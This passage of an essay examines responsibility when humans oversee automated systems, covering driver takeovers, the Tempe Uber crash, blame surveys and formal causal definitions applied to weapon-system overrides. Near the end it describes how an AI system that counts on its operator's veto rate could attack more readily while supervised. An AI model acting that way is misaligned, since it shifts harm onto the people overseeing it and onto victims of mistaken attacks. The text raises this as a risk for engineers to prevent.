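Stepping in did not immediately make drivers safe. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, meaning the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, its lowest value was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the danger was on average greatest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. So for a second or more, a driver may control the pedals without yet having much control over whether the cars collide.

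The data cannot show how often operators fail to step in, because every case in the collection is a takeover. A driver who looked at a phone while the car hit something would not appear in the collection unless the system switched off. For the same reason, the 65.6 percent is not the chance that a supervising driver will notice a danger.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The software was driving, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds:

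| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software registered an emergency, then held back for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to avoid false alarms |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | An alert sounded |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took over the steering |

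If we consider only the last second, this is a case of late warning. No driver could have used an alert that came a fifth of a second before the impact, and the second she had after looking up was much shorter than the usual takeover time. But her job was to watch the road, and the board found that she had been looking at her phone during the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This is Fischer's second condition applied to her earlier choice, since it concerns what would have happened if she had been watching. The board also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

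Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman write that the prosecutors held her ultimately responsible for the car's safe operation even though the automation was driving. In their view, the prosecutors ignored complacency as an excuse when they decided to charge her, though that excuse may have helped keep her out of jail.

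Complacency can explain why someone's attention drifts, but it is a less convincing excuse for watching a phone when the job is to watch the road. Complacency counts more heavily against Uber, which relied on the operator to catch what its software missed. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, a review of accidents with automated vehicles, finds a mismatch between the responsibility people assign to the human and the human's ability to fulfil the role. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame and so protects a faulty system. The Tempe operator partly fits this description, because she was the only person prosecutors charged, but she was also at fault.

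With newer cars, it may be impossible to trace blame to the driver's earlier choice. At Level 3 automation, the driver may read or watch a video but must take over when the car signals. The United Nations standard for lane-keeping systems gives the driver ten seconds to do so. A driver who was watching a film when the signal came did nothing wrong by watching it. Widen and Koopman point out that ten seconds may be too few if the car is already in a position from which nobody could recover. Yet they warned in 2023 that an American court was free to hold the driver liable, whatever the manufacturer said about the car.

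### What surveys of blame can show

Courts and juries divide blame partly by common sense, which researchers can study by giving people invented cases. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues described cars controlled jointly by two drivers, each of whom could be a human or a machine, and asked people to assign blame for a pedestrian's death. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Ruth's bus with a working button is such a case, because the bus misread the man and she let it drive on. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would react too mildly to faults in the machines.

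Other results differ. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two studies of autonomous vehicles, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed the systems more than the humans. Studies in healthcare and farming found different patterns again. These findings need not contradict each other, because the invented stories used in the studies differ in what the human and the machine did, but they do not support a general rule about who gets the blame.

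In Carro and Lagnado's own experiments, an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the system chose to hack, the system averaged 74 and the user 50. When the user had told it to hack, the user averaged 87 and the system 47. This user started the system and was not a standby operator, so we cannot apply these numbers to Ruth. But another result may matter for her. When the story also included the system's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but the addition did not reduce how much they saw the system as a cause. A survey that mentions only a car and its driver may therefore exaggerate the driver's share.

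Surveys about Frankfurt cases face a further difficulty, since the participants have to accept that the agent had no alternative. Jason Miller and Adam Feltz (2011) found that most people still held such agents responsible, and Cova's survey of the security guard later found the same. In 2017 Cova tested the stories in Swenson's argument, together with two ordinary ones without sharks or observers. He assigned each of 295 Americans to one story and asked them to rate statements from 1 for full disagreement to 7 for full agreement. Four of the stories end with the child's death:

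| Story | John is responsible for the death | John could have saved the child | John omitted to save the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 5.67 | 6.37 | 6.15 |
| Sharks | 4.34 | 3.40 | 5.50 |
| Penned-in Sharks | 5.24 | 4.45 | 5.84 |
| Sloth | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.64 |

On average, participants did hold John least responsible in Sharks, but their answers clustered at opposite ends of the scale, so the verdict that philosophers treat as obvious was not obvious to them. In Hero, where John saves the child, the average responsibility rating was 5.80, higher than in any of the four stories above.

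Cova then calculated how well three other judgments predicted the ratings of responsibility. The best predictor was whether John's behaviour explained the outcome, with a standardised weight of 0.51. Whether he really did or omitted the thing in question had a weight of 0.27, and whether he could have done otherwise only 0.14. Cova concludes that people judge responsibility mainly by whether the person's behaviour explains the outcome. But these figures are correlations, and people who already blame John may be more willing to say that his behaviour explains the death because they blame him.

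The participants also did not always accept the stories as Cova meant them. In Hero, John is meant to be unable to do otherwise, but the average agreement that he could have was 4.55, above the midpoint. The wording may be part of the reason, because in the printed version the observer would have acted if John had considered *rescuing* the child, which is what John did. If the participants read that version, Hero was not a proper Frankfurt case, and its high rating is little evidence of whether people think responsibility requires alternatives.

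Even a faultless survey would show only what people judge, and most people can be wrong about responsibility. But surveys can test claims about ordinary language, and this result counts against Cova's argument that John does not omit to save the child in Sharks because he never had the opportunity. The participants mostly doubted that John could have saved the child but still agreed, at 5.50 out of 7, that he omitted to. If jurors talk the same way, Ruth's lawyer would probably do better to argue that her omission did not explain the man's injuries than to deny that she omitted to stop the bus.

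## How formal definitions of responsibility treat overrides

Computer scientists have defined causation and responsibility precisely enough to calculate answers to causal questions, such as whether Ruth's failure to press the button explains the man's injuries. Their definitions give different results for overrides, mainly because some make responsibility depend on what caused the harm and others on who could have prevented it.

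### Two causal models

A structural causal model represents a situation by variables and equations. In the simplest models, each variable stands for an event and has the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For a lamp, the equation might be "light = switch and power". To work out what would have happened if things had been different, we set a variable by hand. We delete its equation, write in the value we want and recalculate whatever depends on it. If the switch is on and we set "light" to 0, as though someone had unscrewed the bulb, the switch stays on because it does not depend on the light. Researchers call this an intervention, but we say "setting a variable" to avoid confusion with an overseer who intervenes.

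Suppose that a weapon system attacks a hospital that it has mistaken for an arms depot. In the veto model, a human operator could have stopped the attack and did not:

harm = machine acts and human does not veto

In the Frankfurt model, the operator also takes the building for a depot and wants it destroyed. She would have ordered another strike if the system had held back:

intervener acts = machine does not act

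harm = machine acts or intervener acts

| Model | What we set by hand | Machine acts | Human acts | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Veto | Machine to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto | Human's veto to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frankfurt | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Frankfurt | Machine to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frankfurt | Machine to 0, intervener to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the veto model, the machine's act and the missing veto are both but-for causes of the harm, since changing either one alone would prevent it. In the Frankfurt model, changing the machine's act alone does not prevent the harm, because the operator then orders the strike. The change prevents the harm only if we also hold the operator fixed at her actual value, idle.

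Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built this step into their definition of causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a version on which an event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. A change to the event would have changed the outcome, if we hold some of the other variables (possibly none) at their actual values.
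3. No smaller part of the event passes the second condition by itself.

In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own if she doesn't. If she had not thrown, Billy would have broken the bottle. But if she had not thrown and Billy had still done nothing, as he actually did, the bottle would have survived, so her throw is a cause. By the same calculation, the machine's act is a cause of the harm in the Frankfurt model. The operator's inaction is not, because the hospital is hit whether or not she also orders a strike.

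Holding the operator at 0 describes a situation that could not arise while she keeps her plan. Fischer's test for guidance control similarly leaves out any triggering event that did not happen. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to this step. In a version where Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, Halpern's method supposes that Billy throws and his rock somehow misses, although no agent makes it miss. The paper compares the two throwers to two assassins who fire at the same person without knowing of each other. Most people would hold both assassins responsible, whichever bullet arrives first.

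Baier and colleagues' own causal test finds the smallest groups that could have avoided the harm if everyone outside the group had kept to their strategy, including conditional strategies such as "order the strike if the system holds back". To divide responsibility within such groups, they use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each member adds when people join the group in every possible order. In the Frankfurt model, neither the machine nor the operator could have avoided the harm alone, but together they could, so each gets a half. In the veto model, either could have avoided it alone, and each again gets a half. An operator who failed to stop an attack therefore gets the same share as one who only stood ready to order it. Baier and colleagues warn against comparing shares across models.

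### Beckers's definition

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines responsibility for an outcome by a causal condition and an epistemic condition about what the agent believed. He also mentions a control condition, but takes an AI system to meet it whenever its action results from the correct operation of its program. This is much less than guidance control requires. Beckers treats responsibility for an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for blameworthiness.

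Beckers's causal condition starts from the lawyer Richard Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. In the veto model, the machine's act and the missing veto guarantee the harm only together, so both are causes. In the Frankfurt model, the machine's act guarantees the harm by itself, and the operator's idleness adds nothing. Beckers also requires that some other choice by the agent would not have caused the outcome along the same causal path or part of it. Without this requirement, if the machine held back and the operator then ordered the strike, the machine's restraint would count as a cause of the harm because it led to her order.

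The epistemic condition compares the agent's action with the alternatives. The agent meets it if, according to the agent's own probabilities, some alternative was better in one of two ways:

1. It would have made the outcome less likely.
2. It would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

In an appendix, Beckers applies these conditions to a Frankfurt case. Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The poisoning causes the death. Jones does not know about Black, so he thinks Smith's death depends entirely on him. Jones therefore meets the conditions for responsibility even though he could not have prevented the death. Beckers finds the causal structure "entirely unproblematic" and is surprised that so few philosophers have used causal models to analyse such cases.

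Beckers's example is about responsibility for a death, whereas most Frankfurt cases are about responsibility for an act. He says the same analysis works for acts. But the models treat Jones's choice as a variable that the modeller can set to 0 or 1, and they don't represent how Jones makes it, so they can't settle the dispute about prior signs.

### The dispute with Braham and van Hees

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees published an influential formal definition of moral responsibility in 2012. They also count a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, but their variables stand for strategies and not for events. Their model of a Frankfurt case amounts to the equation

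death = Jones poisons or Black adopts his strategy

Black has adopted his strategy, so the right-hand side contains two sufficient conditions, and both Jones and Black count as causes of the death. Braham and van Hees admit that their definition can't handle conditional strategies like Black's, but reply that the question is only about Jones. Beckers answers that one can't defend a theory by considering only its sensible results. He adds that causes are events, omissions, or properties of these, and that a conditional strategy is none of them.

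For a weapon system, the two definitions differ over standing orders. Braham and van Hees's definition counts an operator who was ready to order the strike as a cause of the strike that the machine carried out by itself, while Beckers's does not. Beckers seems right about causation, because her readiness contributed nothing to the attack. Someone who wants to condemn her plan can do so without counting her as a cause of the harm.

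They also disagree about what an agent should minimise. Braham and van Hees compare only the probabilities that the agent's choices would *cause* the outcome. Beckers objects with a story about two assassins who each have a switch connected to a bomb. The bomb will certainly explode if the second assassin turns his switch on. Otherwise it will explode only if the first assassin turns hers on, which he thinks has a probability of 0.6. He turns his on, she leaves hers off, and the bomb explodes. He has raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but because of how the detonators are wired, he has lowered the probability that his own choice would cause it, from 0.6 to 0.4. On Braham and van Hees's condition he would not be responsible, which is hard to believe. Beckers therefore compares the probability of the outcome first and uses the probability of causing it only to break ties.

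### The dispute with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving costs aside, the degree of blameworthiness of an action for an outcome is

Pr(outcome if the agent does this) − Pr(outcome if the agent does the best alternative)

or 0 if the difference is negative. If the alternative costs the agent more, they multiply the result by (N − extra cost)/N, where N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the cost excuses. Suppose that an operator can certainly prevent a collision by stopping a bus, and that N is 100. If stopping costs her one unit, because of a form she must fill in, her degree for not stopping is 0.99. If it costs 40 units, because she would be injured herself, the degree is 0.6.

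Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this to the same story about Jones, Smith and Black. The poisoning is a cause of Smith's death. If Jones is sure that Black would otherwise get him to kill Smith, his degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he intends to kill Smith. The less likely Black is to succeed, the more blameworthy Jones is. They find this reasonable and give a political example, in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army plans to install even if the candidate loses. If the army is certain to succeed, Jones is not blameworthy for the outcome. Since nobody can really be certain of that, he will usually be blameworthy to some small degree.

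Beckers rejects the zero that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition assigns. Under that definition, if each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, none of them changes the probability of the death, so nobody is responsible. Beckers's second epistemic clause makes each member responsible, because each could have refused to be a cause without making the death more likely. Jones would likewise be responsible even if he knew about Black. This fits Frankfurt's reasoning better, because if Jones knows about Black but acts for his own reasons, Black still doesn't explain what Jones did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition could be defended on the grounds that its number measures blame for an outcome, and one can condemn what Jones meant to do without it.

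The difference can be large for overrides. Suppose the operator in the Frankfurt model would have ordered the strike with a probability of 0.9 if the machine had held back. The attack raises the chance of harm from 0.9 to 1, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree is 0.1. Beckers's graded measure adds a second term for how much the agent raised the probability of *causing* the harm. That term is 1 here, because the machine is sure to cause the harm if it attacks and sure not to if it holds back. Beckers multiplies the term by a weight, α, whose value he leaves open. If α is 0.5, the total is 0.6.

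They also differ about whose probabilities count. Beckers uses the agent's own, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow whatever distribution is most appropriate, such as the one a doctor would have had if he had read the warnings about a drug. In the veto model, suppose a designer wrongly believes that the operator will catch every mistaken attack. By the designer's own probabilities, releasing the system never leads to harm, so Beckers's epistemic condition excuses the designer. But if the evidence showed that operators catch only 72 percent of such attacks, then under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the appropriate probability that a mistaken attack goes through is 0.28, and the designer no longer has this excuse.

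Beckers also criticises Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation. In a case he takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his obedient gang to shoot a man, and he and the gang all shoot at the same moment. Whether the man dies depends entirely on the leader's decision, so on Halpern's version of the definition only the leader is a cause of the death. Beckers's definition counts the other shooters as causes too. A network of weapons that all fire when the first one does has the same structure.

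### Having a strategy that guarantees prevention

Other researchers base responsibility on power instead of causation. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some earlier point, the agent had a strategy to prevent it whatever the others did. If agents lack information, they must also have known what the strategy was. A person who draws the short straw could have drawn the long one but did not know which it was, so under this definition they are not responsible for drawing the short one.

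The main example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer can't turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch alone. If an enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons and the president does not authorise a retaliatory strike, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate. The president could not have guaranteed a strike, because either officer might have left a key unturned, and the officers could not have guaranteed one either.

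Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap, meaning an outcome for which no single agent is responsible. Unlike the gap that worried Sparrow, this one comes from how a procedure divides power, and it would arise even if everyone involved were a fully responsible adult.

They prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent could have guaranteed either outcome. They give the example of a dean who may decide a question alone or pass it to a committee. If the dean passes it on, the dean is responsible for the majority's decision and no committee member is.

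Under the same definition, someone who did nothing wrong can be responsible, so responsibility in this sense is clearly different from blame. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit by a lorry that was too heavy to stop. He could have guaranteed that there would be no collision by driving on, but the lorry driver had no such option, so only the driver who braked is responsible.

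These researchers credit the definition to Frankfurt. Naumov and Tao quote his sentence that a person is responsible "only if he could have done otherwise" and call it Frankfurt's principle. Jiang and Naumov call it Frankfurt's definition of responsibility. But Frankfurt wrote the sentence to state PAP, which he then rejected. PAP is also not a definition, because it makes alternatives necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Jiang and Naumov do mention in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) that philosophers have argued for and against the principle. The mistake does not affect the theorems, but a designer who adopts the definition on Frankfurt's authority will conclude that Jones is not responsible for Smith's death because he had no strategy to prevent it, whereas Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible.

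Under these definitions, the veto model has two responsible agents, because the machine could have held back and the human could have vetoed. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and regard it as a defect, since each party can blame the other. The Frankfurt model has no responsible agent. *Higher-Order Responsibility* gives an example with the same structure. Two factories each hold enough pollutant to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first and dumps its waste, and factory B does not. Neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live. If A had held back, B might still have dumped its waste, and by the time B decided, the fish were already doomed.

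Jiang and Naumov close such gaps with second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for nobody being responsible. If A had held back and the fish had died anyway, B would have been responsible, because B alone could then have saved them. A could therefore have prevented the gap. In the same way, Jones could have ensured that someone else would be responsible for Smith's death. This is close to the reply that it was at least up to Jones whether he killed Smith on his own.

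*Higher-Order Responsibility* also describes the main alternative, which holds a group responsible if its members could have prevented the harm together. In the Frankfurt model that group would be the machine and the idle operator. A third approach holds agents responsible for what they see to, which is roughly what their actions guarantee. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such accounts rest on a different conception of responsibility. The machine in the Frankfurt model sees to the harm, since its attack destroys the hospital whatever the operator does. The machine in the veto model does not see to the harm, because the operator could still stop the attack.

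### The verdicts compared

The table below applies each definition to both models. It assumes that the agents knew what was happening and thought their choices might affect the outcome. Each author uses "responsible" in their own sense, and when applied to a machine the word may be only shorthand for the position of the people behind it.

| Definition | Veto: machine | Veto: human | Frankfurt: machine | Frankfurt: human |
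|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causation | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Cause, with some blame | Cause, with some blame | Cause, with less blame the surer the backup | Not a cause |
| Braham and van Hees | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Beckers | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Guaranteed prevention | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |

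The definitions in the table all give the same result for the veto model, which covers the usual case of a machine doing harm that its operator was supposed to stop. They differ on the Frankfurt model, where the machine's alternative would have made no difference. An ordinary safety override has the same structure as the Frankfurt model when the machine behaves well, and Beckers's definition then counts the machine's restraint as a cause of the safe result.

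Applying the definitions to Ruth's dead button gives two different verdicts, neither of which comes from the papers themselves. The bus hits the man if it fails to brake and either Ruth does not press the button or the wire is loose. On Beckers's definition, Ruth's omission is a cause, because together with the bus's failure to brake it guarantees the collision whatever the state of the wire. She also believed that pressing the button would have stopped the bus, so she is responsible for the injuries. On the guaranteed-prevention definition she is not responsible, because pressing the dead button would not have guaranteed that the bus stopped.

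Most philosophers want to say that Jones is responsible for his act and that John is not responsible for the drowning in Sharks, which has the same structure as Ruth's case. Neither definition gives both verdicts. Beckers's definition makes both Jones and Ruth responsible, and guaranteed prevention makes neither responsible, as Swenson's challenge would lead one to expect. But a defender of the usual verdicts could treat Sharks as a counterexample to Beckers's definition, just as Beckers uses the obedient gang against Halpern's.

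### What a choice of definition commits a designer or regulator to

A regulator who adopts guaranteed prevention has to make sure that somebody can always guarantee a good outcome. An override that works 72 percent of the time doesn't count as a guarantee, so under this definition an operator who ignored it is not responsible. In studies of committee decisions, Braham and van Hees and others avoid this result by taking "could have done otherwise" to mean that a person failed to take the most effective available step. Their reading would make the operator responsible.

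The definition also lets people escape responsibility when there are backups. If a commander assigns two independent weapons to a target and either is enough to destroy it, neither operator can prevent the destruction alone, so neither is responsible. The commander may still be responsible, since the commander could have assigned neither weapon. But if two commanders each send a weapon without consulting the other, nobody is responsible for the result. A regulator would then also need second-order or group responsibility.

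An override that can only stop an action can leave a responsibility gap when a needed action does not happen. Suppose a gate opens only if a program requests it and a guard then agrees. If the gate wrongly opens, either could have prevented it. If the program never makes the request and a worker is trapped behind the gate, the guard could not have opened it, and the program could not have guaranteed that the guard would agree. The missile procedure has the same weakness, as do American clemency rules that require both a board and the governor to agree to spare a prisoner. Letting the guard open the gate without a request closes the gap, provided that the guard can see the worker.

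Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, a designer is less to blame for a dangerous machine the better its overseer is. This is sensible if the overseer really is good, but it also gives designers a reason to claim that she is. A regulator using the measure would therefore have to require evidence of how often overseers catch errors, and judge designers by that evidence instead of by the designers' own expectations.

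To apply Beckers's definition, investigators need to know which process actually produced the harm, who stayed idle and what each party believed at the time. Logs that record only the outcome and the absence of an override would not be enough.

Beckers also suggests that an AI system could itself use the definition to try to avoid becoming responsible for harm. But if the system's estimate of harm takes into account that the operator stops 72 percent of mistaken attacks, it will put the risk of harm from a mistaken attack at 0.28 instead of 1. A system that weighs this risk against the benefits of attacking will then attack more readily when the operator is supervising it. Engineers could prevent this by making the system calculate the risk as though nobody could veto its decisions.

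The epistemic condition also affects how designers should treat operators. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. These findings concern only perceptions, but the study's recommendation also follows from Beckers's two conditions. If the purpose of oversight is to prevent wrongful harm, the interface should help overseers understand the situation and the system's limits, and give them a real causal connection to what the system does. If the purpose is only better performance, these may matter less, but overseers still need to know what they will have to answer for, or they may end up as scapegoats.
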